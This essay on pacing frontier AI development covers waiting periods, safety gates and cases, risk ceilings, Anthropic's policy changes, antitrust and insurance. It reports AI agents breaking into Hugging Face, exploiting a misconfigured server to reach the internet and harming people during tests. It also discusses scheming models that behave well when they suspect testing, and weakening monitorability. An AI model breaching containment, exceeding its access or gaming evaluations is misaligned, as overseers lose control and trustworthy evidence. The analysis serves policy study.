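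Extending the rule to small models would close this gap, but it would also cover many harmless ones. A regulator could instead adopt the other definition that elifland and romeo give, under which a developer may use any model that is no more capable than those it had trained by the earlier date. A more capable small model would then have to wait, just as a large one would. This makes the rule fairer, but the regulator would again face the problem of measuring capability.

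If a developer sells a model during its waiting period, an outside startup could use it for AI research from the first day and sell the results back to the developer. A "uniform" wait, which would also keep the model from outside users, would be much harder to evade. But customers would have to wait for every new model, and the developer would lose the revenue that makes an internal-only wait relatively cheap. A developer could also forbid customers to use the model for AI research, but it would have to recognise that research among millions of ordinary programming tasks.

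The hardest distinction to draw is between safety work and capability work. Suppose a company uses its new model during the wait to find out why an older one cheats on programming tests, and the new model writes a better grader that catches the cheating. If the company then trains its next model with that grader, the next model will probably be both more honest and better at programming. Lifland and colleagues consider SB 27's definition good but somewhat vague, and think it may need to be more specific to be enforceable. The rule should also cover material that a company generates during the wait and stores for later. Otherwise a "safety" project could produce training data for two months, and the company could train on it the day the wait ends.

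Allowing only safety testing, as annawang proposes, would remove much of this ambiguity. But it would also stop developers from using the best available model for wider safety research, which is one of the main purposes of the extra time.

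## Making further development depend on evidence of safety

A safety gate lets a developer go ahead only once it has shown that its model meets a safety standard, which could take a week or several years. A waiting period, by contrast, ends on a fixed date regardless of what tests of the model have found by then. Caps and waiting periods slow every developer by the same rule, whereas a gate slows only those whose safety work has fallen behind their models. To apply a gate, somebody has to judge whether a model is safe enough, and people disagree about whether anyone can do that well yet.

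### From a capability threshold to a blocked model

Most gates are if-then commitments. If a model has a particular dangerous capability, the developer must have particular protections in place. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) discusses models that could help someone build a chemical or biological weapon. A gate against that danger would have four steps.

1. A regulator, or the developer itself, sets a capability threshold, such as being able to guide a person without expert training through making a biological weapon.
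2. Testers find out whether the model reaches the threshold. They switch its safeguards off and try hard to bring out any hidden ability.
3. If it does, the developer adds protections to match. These might be training the model to refuse, filters that block dangerous conversations, and enough security to stop thieves from copying the weights and removing the refusals.
4. Until assessors agree that the protections work, the developer may not take the next step, whether that is further training, internal deployment or release.

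The third step can delay a model for a long time. In 2024, people could "jailbreak" models (get them to break their rules) with certain patterns of dialogue, and nobody knew how to make a model reliably refuse harmful requests without refusing almost everything. Protections still lag behind capabilities. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic stopped the general release of new frontier models in November so that its safety and security measures could keep up.

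Testing every model in this way would be expensive, so a gate needs a simple rule for choosing which models to test. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that in June 2026 Amodei proposed that any model trained with more than a set amount of compute should face an independent investigation before its public launch. Anthropic's framework would also require developers to publish summaries of their own tests and have them reviewed by at least one qualified outsider (Quartz, 2026). A compute trigger has the same weakness as SB 27's exemption for small models, because better algorithms can make a small model dangerous.

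The idea of making AI development depend on evidence of safety is older than the debate about pacing. Anthropic wrote for the UK's 2023 AI Safety Summit that missing a safety deadline should directly affect a company's ability to keep training models and ship products on time. Companies have since weakened some of the safety conditions they set for themselves.

### What a safety case contains

To pass a gate, a developer usually has to present a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The use matters because a model that is safe as a chatbot may be unsafe as an agent with access to the company's servers.

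Suppose a developer has to show that using a new model as a coding agent inside the company won't lead to a loss of control. The developer could argue that the model is too weak to cause a disaster, and support this with capability tests. It could argue that the model might try to cause one but that monitoring and limited access would stop it, and support this with the results of attacks on those defences. Or it could argue that the model wouldn't try, and support this with tests of its behaviour and whatever researchers can learn from its internal workings.

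The first argument is the easiest to check, but it stops working as models improve. Developers then have to rely on the other two, and the second has been getting weaker. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests frontier models before release. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let a monitor catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, some faster than AISI anticipated.

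Proposals differ on who should judge the case. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) describes a version in which the company presents its argument to third-party auditors and, if they find it unconvincing, halts development until it has dealt with their concerns. Amodei would have companies write risk assessments, and have government agencies or organisations they license test the models as well. The government could then block a model that posed an unacceptable risk.

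### Why a gate at release comes too late

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test of research models. A safety requirement that applied only to public release would not have prevented this. It also would not stop a developer from using an unsafe model to build its successor, or a thief from stealing the model. Amodei's June proposal concerned public launches, but his November principles, as quoted by Lifland, would require a risk assessment each time a company begins training a new frontier model or deploying one internally.

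Assessors at a training gate have to judge a model that doesn't exist yet. They can extrapolate from the previous model, and they can examine whether the company's security could protect the new weights and whether its monitors could follow a more capable agent. The gate is therefore mostly a test of whether the developer is ready.

Both leading companies have recently held back training for safety reasons. The Chinese news site Huxiu (2026) reports that on August 18, after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for some of its frontier models. During the pause, researchers had to secure their test environments, extend monitoring and gather more evidence that the models behaved reliably. On September 20, another internal model exploited a misconfigured server to get limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training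 and evaluation of its most advanced models. Eight days later it cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

Anthropic delayed training without an incident prompting it. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company postponed pretraining, the initial stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure model weights and improve alignment. ABC News reported that the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

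These cases show that a developer can stop a training run at short notice. They are weaker evidence that gates work, because OpenAI stopped after things had gone wrong, and Anthropic decides for itself when it is satisfied. Holding back a single run also gains little time if other research continues. In the AI Futures Project's model, Anthropic's six-week hold delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks this slightly underestimates the delay.

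### A ceiling of 1 percent a month

A gate can also apply to the total risk a company creates, rather than to one capability at a time. In August, the AI Futures Project suggested that third-party assessors enforce a maximum level of risk, for example that companies "must incur less than 1% existential risk per month". Existential risk is the chance of a disaster that wipes out humanity or permanently ruins its future.

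One percent sounds small, but it compounds. A world that runs a 1 percent risk every month has a 0.99^12, or 88.6 percent, chance of getting through the year, so the yearly risk is about 11 percent. The total also depends on whether the companies share one allowance or get one each. If five companies each ran the maximum risk, independently of one another, the figures would be:

| Time at the ceiling | One shared allowance | Five separate allowances |
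|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1% | 5% |
| 1 year | 11% | 45% |
| 5 years | 45% | 95% |

A law that did not specify this could permit several times the risk its drafters intended. Keeping industry-wide risk to 1 percent a year would require a shared monthly ceiling of about 0.08 percent.

Even the looser ceiling could allow much less risk than the present course. In Gan's scenario with three racing labs, the chance of catastrophe was 75 percent over 18 months, which is equivalent to a constant risk of 7.4 percent a month. A 25 percent chance over the same period would be equivalent to 1.6 percent a month. If those catastrophes were existential, both rates would exceed the ceiling.

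Nobody can measure the risk of AI causing an existential disaster to within a percentage point. Engineers can estimate how often an aircraft part fails because many have failed, but AI has never caused an existential disaster, so there is no failure rate to start from. Suppose one competent assessor puts the monthly risk at 0.3 percent and another puts it at 3 percent. If the maximum allowed risk lies between those figures, the company could continue under the first estimate but would have to stop under the second, and no available experiment could show which was right. A ceiling could still be useful when nearly every assessor thinks the risk is far above it. It would be least reliable when estimates are close to the limit, which is also when companies would have most reason to dispute them.

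The forum post *AI companies are unlikely to make high assurance safety* shows how much evidence a strong safety case would need. Even on very optimistic assumptions, a developer trying to bring existential risk down to 0.25 percent would still need one more argument with a likelihood ratio of 13 to 1, meaning evidence 13 times as likely to appear if the model were safe as if it were dangerous. By Bayes' rule, that evidence would lower the risk from about 3.2 percent to 0.25 percent. The post describes this last step as quite difficult because the worry is scheming, in which a model hides its real aims and behaves well when watched. Someone can reasonably think there is an 80 percent chance that scheming isn't a problem and still have no good way to rule out the other 20 percent.

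### When the model suspects a test

Most evidence about whether a model would misbehave comes from watching it in tests, but a model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it otherwise would. Transluce's finding that frontier models are more cautious with AI lab staff suggests that their behaviour can depend on who seems to be watching. AISI wrote in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that developers cannot yet guarantee that agents will always behave as intended. A safety case therefore can't assume that good behaviour in tests will continue afterwards.

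If a new model breaks the rules in far fewer tests than its predecessor, the improvement could come from better training or from a better ability to recognise tests, and evaluators can't tell which from the results alone. A model that suspects it is being tested isn't necessarily being deceptive, since it may still behave exactly as it would have otherwise.

An example with invented numbers shows why a model's suspicion that it is being tested still matters so much to a safety case. Suppose assessors start with a 20 percent chance that a model is scheming. To lower this to 1 percent, they need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 25 to 1. Suppose also that a scheming model would suspect 95 percent of the tests and behave perfectly in those, but misbehave in the rest. It would pass any one test with a probability of 0.95, so a single clean result is very little evidence against scheming.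 But it would pass 63 independent tests only about 4 percent of the time, so 63 clean results would be enough.

If the schemer misbehaved in only one in a hundred of the tests it didn't suspect, assessors would need about 6,400 clean results, and no number would be enough if it suspected every test. Real tests also resemble one another, so a model that recognises one will probably recognise many. Building realistic tests that models don't recognise would therefore improve a gate more than running the existing ones more often.

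### The November dispute

In August, the AI Futures Project called a well-run risk ceiling ideal. On November 30, Alek Westover argued in the group's name that safety cases were the wrong way to pace development "right now". Westover accepts that risk assessment should inform the pace of development, but objects to making it the only limit while the science is immature.

Westover's central argument is that developers should not wait for a warning before stopping development, even if they had a magic box that always knew whether deploying a model in a certain way would cause direct harm. A developer can create danger without deploying anything, because spies could steal its algorithms and build the dangerous model themselves. Waiting also makes an agreement with rivals harder, since they have little reason to believe a company that promises to stop later, and a sudden stop leaves little time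 to negotiate. Westover compares waiting for a warning to driving towards a cliff and braking near the edge, when the brakes may be weaker than the driver thought.

The argument about theft is weaker against Amodei's version than against the one Westover describes. Amodei wants to block training as well as deployment, and to require "corresponding improvements in safety and security", so a company with poor security would in principle be stopped before it had a model worth stealing. The braking argument is harder to answer. A regulator could set the threshold well short of the danger, but choosing how far short would require a kind of risk estimate that nobody can yet make. A late stop also leaves little time for safety work before rivals catch up. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026) estimates that if Anthropic raced to the most capable AI it could control and then paused, it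 would have less than a month of lead to use.

Westover also doubts that assessors would hold companies back. Nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Assessors will therefore rely on contestable judgments, under great pressure to let development continue, and Westover expects companies to carry on dangerously "with a stamp of approval". METR's criticisms of Anthropic's risk reports are some evidence that assessors can resist such pressure. But METR's verdict never stopped a model, so nobody knows how well METR would resist if billions of dollars depended on its verdict.

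Amodei objects to thinking of AI development as "rolling a set of grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds. In his view, whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they are willing to hold it back. If so, a rule about speed alone, such as a 15 percent compute cap, does not address most of what determines the risk, because it applies equally to careful and reckless developers.

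The AI Futures Project itself gave the best example of something a gate could do that a cap can't. Suppose researchers find a safer kind of algorithm that is only a tenth as efficient. A company that adopted it under a compute cap would fall far behind its rivals, but a risk ceiling would give the companies a reason to adopt it together, because it would lower the risk each of them had to account for. A gate would also let them advance when the safety case was strong, which would give them longer to use capable models for safety research.

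Evan Hubinger prefers blocking internal deployment to moving compute. This also supports a gate, since Hubinger discusses blocking deployment mostly as part of a system of risk assessments, according to elifland and romeo. A gate at internal deployment is sensible because the decision comes before a new model gets real work and access inside the company.

This case for gates depends on whether careful work can make the risk small. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it, but accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems. If Amodei is right, a gate applied honestly would open every so often and set a reasonable pace. But Lifland thinks getting the risk very low will take many years of slower progress, in which case the gate would stay shut for most of that time and amount to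 the pause that Amodei rejects.

Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, distinguishes risk evaluation (tracking and forecasting how dangerous a development is) from capability restraint (being able to hold development back). A gate ties restraint to evaluation, so poor evaluation produces poor restraint, whereas a cap or a wait works even if nobody knows the risk. So does moving compute from customers to safety research, which Gan found to be nearly the best rule whether the chance of catastrophe at full speed was 75 or 25 percent. A regulator could adopt that rule without settling which figure was right, but would have to settle it to apply a risk ceiling.

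For now, Westover has the better argument about what should set the speed of development. Westover's stopgaps include waiting six months before using new models for research and capping companies' research compute at 10 percent of its level at the end of 2026. Amodei is right that such limits don't reward developers for being careful. A regulator could get some of the benefit of both approaches by letting a bad safety assessment stop a model without letting a good one lift the cap. Pachocki of OpenAI has proposed another mixture, in which companies would share limits that they would not cross until they were much better at understanding and monitoring their models.

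### What a mature gate would need

For a safety gate to set the pace by itself, developers and assessors would have to agree on the tests, and on which results would stop further development, before anyone saw a score. Otherwise they would argue after each failure about whether the test was fair. The AI Futures Project proposes keeping some of the benchmarks private so that companies can't train their models to pass them.

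Assessors must be independent of the companies and have laboratories that can contain the models. AISI learned the need for containment in the summer of 2026, when agents in one of its own cyber tests used their internet access to act against real people. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) describes how the institute paused its riskiest cyber evaluations, tightened internet controls, added live monitoring and reconsidered its test design. By October 1 it could resume most of its work. If a law had required those tests, the pause would have held up every model waiting for one, unless the law let untested models through. A testing requirement therefore needs more than one qualified assessor and a rule for what happens when none is available.

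Companies also need a way to appeal. Amodei wants any decision to block a model to follow "a well-defined administrative process", so that officials can't make arbitrary or secret judgments. Lifland supports giving the government the power to block models but thinks contested judgments are unavoidable given the current state of risk science. Westover adds that vague standards make it easy to favour one company over another. Written reasons would help, since a company could compare its refusal with a rival's approval.

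An appeal should go to people who did not make the first decision, and the model should stay blocked until they rule. A fixed deadline for their ruling would keep a mistaken refusal from causing a long pause. Under the emergency exception that annawang proposes for waiting periods, for example, a standards body must confirm or revoke the auditor's decision within a set number of days. The same proposal would penalise a developer that wrongly claimed its model was too weak to need testing. To catch that, the auditor has to know which models the company is training. This is one reason Dean and Larsen argue that even pacing schemes built on safety requirements benefit from verified compute disclosures.

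## What companies can do alone and together

Companies can cap their research compute, delay a model or refuse to train one without a law requiring it. Safety gates began as rules that companies wrote for themselves. Such a rule is hard to keep when it gets expensive and rivals have no equivalent. The obvious remedy is an agreement among the rivals, but that may be illegal.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

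The best-known of these rules is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Its first version (Anthropic, 2023) set out AI Safety Levels, modelled loosely on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Each level matched a set of dangerous capabilities with the protections they required. If its models' capabilities outpaced its protections, the company would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models".

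Anthropic planned to test for the next level after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that counts better algorithms as well as more chips. It aimed to set the tests to trigger early, with a sixfold margin, so it could stop before a model became dangerous. It also promised to manage its finances so it could afford a pause.

Anthropic wrote in a footnote that it would not be acceptable for its models to pose a catastrophic risk just because other companies' models did. It made an exception only for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state being about to cause a global catastrophe.

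That exception grew. Under the version of the policy in force from May 2025, Anthropic still had to pause training if a model needed stronger security than the company had. But if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own, because its contribution to the total risk would be small. If it did, it would have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

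In February 2026, the third version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) dropped the general promise to pause. It separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Security strong enough to stop most governments from stealing a model is now only a recommendation.

| Version | If Anthropic's safeguards aren't ready | If a rival is less careful |
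|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Pause training or delay deployment | No change, except in an extreme emergency |
| May 2025 | Use interim protections, or else withdraw the model or pause training | Anthropic may lower its safeguards |
| February 2026 | Delay only in two special cases | Anthropic keeps to a shorter list of its own commitments |

In the first special case, Anthropic has a highly capable model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes its lead is significant. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can already make that argument. It will then delay until it is at least as safe as they are.

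Neither case is likely to arise soon. American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Amodei (quoted by Lotz), so a clear lead would be unusual. The second case requires Anthropic to know how safe all its leading rivals are. Embedded evaluators at every company could provide some of that information, which would make this clause more useful than it looks now.

In April, after readers asked for clarification, Anthropic added a sentence confirming that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit.

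### Why Anthropic gave up the promise

Anthropic's main reason was that the risk depends on what every developer does. If one company paused while the others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the company that paused would no longer be able to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

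Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons when it announced the change. The capability thresholds were ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before the results came in. The US federal government had also lost interest in safety rules, and the think tank RAND had judged the highest level of security "currently not possible".

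Another fault of the old policy was that it gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that it had crossed a threshold, because crossing one would have triggered very costly protections or even a pause. Williams and Freund describe this problem in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for GovAI, a research centre on AI governance.

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came round to it. They thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, and that it was better to admit this than to leave the promise in place and use its escape clause. But they recognise that a pause would have been a credible sign that Anthropic considered the danger serious, and might have moved governments to act. A report that calls the risk unacceptable and then justifies going ahead would not have the same effect.

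Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some concluded no AI company's safety promises are worth anything.

Anthropic's old policy did change what the company built. To comply, it developed filters against chemical and biological weapons, and in May 2025 it activated a stricter set of safeguards at what it calls reasonable cost. The promise worked while the required protections were affordable, but Anthropic withdrew it before the expensive ones were due, so nobody knows whether it would have paused.

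The change mattered by late 2026, when Anthropic had announced that AI was speeding up its research enough to meet the policy's threshold. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish summary of Financial Times reporting, says that the company had activated part of the policy by the time it listed its shares in November. Under the old version, Anthropic would have had to pause if it reached that threshold without the stronger security the policy called for, unless it used the escape clause. At the same threshold, the February version calls for ambitious security research, central logs of all critical AI development, alignment assessments and an outside review of the company's published risk reports.

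The new policy relies more on public goals, which Anthropic describes as targets rather than hard commitments. For example, it planned to build an internal system that could get past its weapons filters at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to try. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company finished the system in October 2026, nearly three months early. Goals like this can lead to useful work, but Anthropic chose the goal and judged the result, which Williams and Freund call "grading its own homework". In April the company gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body it consults on changes to the policy, the power to request external reviews of risk reports and approve the reviewers.

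### What other companies do if a rival moves first

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also allowed for their safeguards to depend on what other developers do. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, and it would announce the adjustment publicly. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 presents its protections as recommendations for the industry as a whole, and the company's adoption of them may depend on whether others adopt similar ones.

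Each of these clauses is reasonable on its own, but together they make safeguards fragile. A single careless release could allow every other developer to loosen its safeguards, and each could correctly say that it had added little to the danger. Anthropic's February policy at least includes the opposite rule, which requires the company to match stronger protections at its rivals.

OpenAI's charter also contains an older promise to stop competing with any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does, and to help that project instead (quoted in Felstead 2025, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*). This would end a race between the two, but OpenAI has to decide whether its rival qualifies, and it has a strong commercial incentive to decide that it does not.

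### What Anthropic did in November 2026

Nine months after dropping its promise to pause, Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model from November to January, stopped the general release of new frontier models, and started its 14-day trial of a waiting period. In a comment under StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Roger Dearnaley points to another sacrifice in Amodei's essay: moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety.

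Lifland estimates that the six-week delay of pretraining gains a median of only two to three days, mainly because research continues during the delay. When training starts in January, it will benefit from better algorithms and six more weeks of experiments.

Delaying a training run, like imposing a waiting period, takes away only the extra speed that the new model would have given the company's researchers. If that model would have made research 6 percent faster (an invented figure), a company that gets it 42 days late loses about two and a half days of progress. Lifland's model is far more detailed, but the same reasoning explains why delaying a training run slows progress so much less than limiting research does.

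Amodei, by contrast, calls six weeks "very substantial". Both views can be right because they concern different things. A company with a three-month lead over its nearest rival could lose half that lead by releasing its next model six weeks late. That is a large sacrifice to gain the world a few days, so a company acting alone should choose its measures carefully.

Companies could gain more time by moving researchers to safety work. By Greenblatt's formula, in which software progress depends on research labour to the power 0.55, moving a tenth of that labour would slow progress by about 6 percent. The delay would be only two or three days over six weeks, but about 20 days over a year, and the researchers would be doing safety work in the meantime. The delay would be shorter if AI agents took over their previous work.

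Stopping general release costs Anthropic revenue and keeps new capabilities away from criminals until its filters improve, but it doesn't slow the company's own research.

Readers of StanislavKrym's post also asked whether the delay was real. One suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining a set of models and planned to spend the next weeks refining them anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably blow the whistle on a fake pause after such a public statement. A better safeguard would be to let METR's embedded staff compare the company's earlier training schedule with how it used its chips in December.

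### The race to the top

Amodei's broader justification for staying at the frontier is a "Race to the Top", by which he means showing that responsible practices are possible, then using competition to spread them. He insists that this does not mean building safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

Amodei's main example is hiring. Many people join Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice, and he asks each of them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Once a few candidates have done so, he writes, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect.

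Some evidence suggests that companies copy one another. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks broadly like Anthropic's within months of its release, and Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have done so since 2023. Laws in California, New York and the European Union then built on these frameworks. It is hard to tell how much of this Anthropic caused, because governments were pressing for such policies at the same time.

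Companies can also copy each other's retreats. Williams and Freund worry that companies that modelled their policies on Anthropic's will use its retreat as an excuse to weaken their own, without adding the new reports and goals that were meant to make up for it.

Amodei acknowledges that a company has more influence on others when it leads, but that leading also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz thinks the influence isn't worth the acceleration. Anthropic's example pushes other companies to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety, and he considers even Anthropic's safety standard "woefully inadequate". Amodei accepts that the strategy also works from second place, though less powerfully, so Anthropic could give up some speed and keep much of its influence. Mowshowitz likes the hiring mechanism but suspects that some candidates name a practice mainly to seem a good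 fit for Anthropic, which would mislead the companies that hear about it.

Dearnaley uses a numerical example to make the case for staying in the race. Suppose AI has an 80 percent chance of going well if Anthropic builds it first and a 60 percent chance if anybody else does. If Anthropic has an even chance of being first, the overall chance of AI going well is 70 percent, and stopping alone would lower it to 60 percent.

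But this assumes that Anthropic's presence doesn't make the race more dangerous. If the extra competition lowered the chance of a good outcome by 10 percentage points whoever won, the benefit would disappear. The models of racing firms suggest that another competitor usually adds risk, but none of them can be used to estimate how much Anthropic adds. The dispute over the company's strategy is largely about the size of this effect.

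On November 18, 2026, the Future of Life Institute, which had published the 2023 pause letter, released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The statement accuses Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The organisers also cite Anthropic's February decision to drop its promise to pause. The signatories include the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker, the institute's chair, Max Tegmark, and some people who want AI to advance faster. The organisers counted more than a thousand signatures within a week.

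Signatures make Amodei's "race to the top" harder for Anthropic to pursue, because that strategy depends on recruits and customers believing that Anthropic is the responsible choice. If candidates started to turn Anthropic down and gave its speed as the reason, that dependence would press the company to slow down. Signatures cannot settle whether Anthropic makes the world safer on balance.

### What shareholders change

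Anthropic's shares began trading the day after that statement. According to the Associated Press, the company raised $81 billion, the most ever in an initial public offering. In 2023 Anthropic had promised to arrange its finances so that it could afford to stop training. That promise is much harder to keep for a company with public shareholders and enormous chip contracts.

Amodei announced the training delay 11 days after the listing, so the listing has not stopped Anthropic from making modest sacrifices. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may weigh a public purpose against profit. They can therefore defend a decision to hold back, but the corporation's legal form doesn't oblige them to make one. Mowshowitz observes that Anthropic sometimes, but not always, does the right thing when it goes against the company's own interests.

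Shareholders could also make an announced pause riskier to fake, because a listed company that misleads investors about something important risks lawsuits and penalties. But the same liability gives the company's lawyers a reason to keep its promises vague. If a company says only that it "may delay development where appropriate", it is hard to show that it broke its promise. Investors' lawsuits are therefore likely to deter false reports more than weak commitments.

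A six-week delay costs little compared with a long pause. A stronger test of Anthropic's independence would be whether it held back a finished model for six months while OpenAI sold an equivalent one. Until that happens, it is prudent to assume that a publicly traded developer will accept delays of weeks on its own but will need its rivals to join it in anything longer.

### How antitrust law treats an agreement to slow down

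If each company is willing to slow down only if the others do, the simplest solution is for them to agree to slow down together. In the United States, such an agreement could be illegal under the Sherman Act, which bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as fixing prices or dividing up customers, as illegal without considering their benefits. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits to it.

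An agreement to train fewer models, or train them later, would restrict output. Customers would get worse products for longer, and companies that no longer had to outdo one another could charge more. Output restriction is one of the main concerns Felstead examines, along with price fixing, market allocation and the sharing of commercially sensitive information.

The companies would reply that they were protecting the public. The Supreme Court rejected a similar defence in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society had banned its members from bidding against one another on price, and argued that cheap bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The court held that competitors cannot justify a restraint by arguing that competition is harmful. The case for a private pacing agreement is uncomfortably close to that argument.

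Agreements to slow research can also lead to antitrust action. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the big American carmakers for conspiring to hold back the development of pollution controls, and the companies settled. A court might treat an agreement among AI companies differently, because it would delay a danger rather than a safety improvement. Few executives would want to take that risk, since companies that break the Sherman Act can owe private plaintiffs three times the damage they caused, and individuals can go to prison.

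Antitrust law punishes agreements between competitors, so a company may slow down on its own, even in response to a rival slowing down. Anthropic's commitment to match careful competitors is therefore probably safer legally than a joint promise with the same effect, but a prosecutor could still treat a series of closely matched public pledges as evidence of a hidden agreement.

### What companies may already do together

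AI companies already cooperate a good deal on safety. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, funds independent safety research and in March 2025 announced an agreement to share information. The same year, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. Such cooperation carries little antitrust risk as long as it excludes prices, customers and product plans, since it doesn't stop any of the companies from competing.

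Felstead also suggests that companies share reports of accidents and near misses, pool compute for safety work, and build models together for safety tests. The most ambitious suggestion is an agreement to pause development if a model breaches a set safety threshold. Such a pause should be easier to defend than a general limit on speed, because it is tied to a specific danger and ends when the companies have dealt with it. But it is still an agreement not to produce something, and companies have had less official guidance on such questions since the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in 2024.

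Companies may avoid useful cooperation even where the law allows it because, as Felstead points out, the mere possibility of an antitrust case can deter them. Felstead also notes that Anthropic asked regulators in 2024 to clarify what was allowed. A developer that doesn't want to slow down can blame antitrust law, so a clear answer from regulators would also show which companies meant what they said about slowing down.

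### Guidance, exemptions and shared standards

The quickest remedy is for the government to bring the companies together. The White House has already endorsed embedded evaluators for the whole industry in its Accord on Super Intelligence. Officials can also review a proposed agreement and announce that they do not intend to challenge it. That would help with testing and information sharing, but official encouragement doesn't make an illegal agreement legal or prevent customers or state attorneys general from suing. A company is unlikely to risk triple damages by relying on an administration's goodwill, which could end at the next election.

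Only Congress can give firmer protection. Felstead proposes building on existing laws for joint research and information sharing. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, for example, requires courts to judge joint research ventures by the rule of reason, and limits plaintiffs to their actual damages if the venture has notified the government. The act would suit a shared safety laboratory, but an agreement to limit capabilities research would probably need an explicit exemption.

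An antitrust exemption is risky because the companies that gain most from slower competition would help to write the rules. Three leading developers could agree on a pace that suited them and on requirements that no newcomer could meet. The risk would be smaller if the exemption covered only limits that a public agency had approved, required an independent check on compliance, excluded agreements on prices and expired after a few years. Congress might find it simpler to impose the limits itself than to write an exemption with all these conditions.

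Common standards avoid some of these problems. Companies in many industries help write technical standards, and courts usually accept this if the process is open and the standard has a real technical purpose. Developers could agree on how to measure research compute, what a safety case should contain, or how to test whether a model recognises when it is being evaluated. Each would then decide for itself what to do with the results. But an agreement that no company may use more than 15 percent of its compute for research would be a limit on output, even if the companies called it a standard.

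Shared measurements can help slow a race, because a company that holds back only while its rivals do could check whether they are by comparing their figures with its own. To avoid antitrust problems, companies could give their sensitive figures to an outside auditor, who would publish only what the others need.

### Insurers that set conditions

An insurer can also impose a rule on several competitors without them having to negotiate it with each other. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) considers when insurers reduce accidents and when they encourage them. Trout works for a company that insures AI, though the company did not fund the research.

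Insured people have less reason to be careful, which economists call moral hazard. But the insurer has to pay for accidents, so it may inspect its customers, charge reckless ones more, or refuse to cover them. Insurance makes an industry safer only if these measures reduce risk more than moral hazard increases it.

Trout thinks it could be at the frontier of AI, because developers now have too little reason to be careful. A company with $1 trillion in assets that causes $5 trillion in damage can pay for only a fifth of it, so the threat of being sued doesn't make the company consider the rest. Competition for market share and overconfident founders make matters worse.

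Ordinary insurance policies tend to exclude catastrophes, so insurers won't fix this by default. Trout proposes a law requiring frontier developers to carry insurance that covers only catastrophic risks, ideally through a single mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. A developer could not meet the requirement with an insurer that it alone owned, because it would then be inspecting itself.

In a mutual insurer with three equal members, a developer would bear only a third of any insured loss it caused, which creates a moral hazard. But its two rivals would bear the rest, so they would have a strong reason to make the mutual inspect that developer properly. The mutual's inspectors could demand better security or monitoring from all three on the same terms. Because competitors would own the mutual, the law would also have to specify what they could use it to agree on.

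The insurance premium probably wouldn't slow any company down. If the chance of a total loss is 1 percent a year, $100 billion of cover would require a yearly premium of about $1 billion, before the insurer's costs. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in half a year, so it could pay that and carry on. If the mutual's experts put the chance at 0.1 percent, the premium would be $100 million. The experts would have as much trouble choosing between these estimates as the assessors at a safety gate would.

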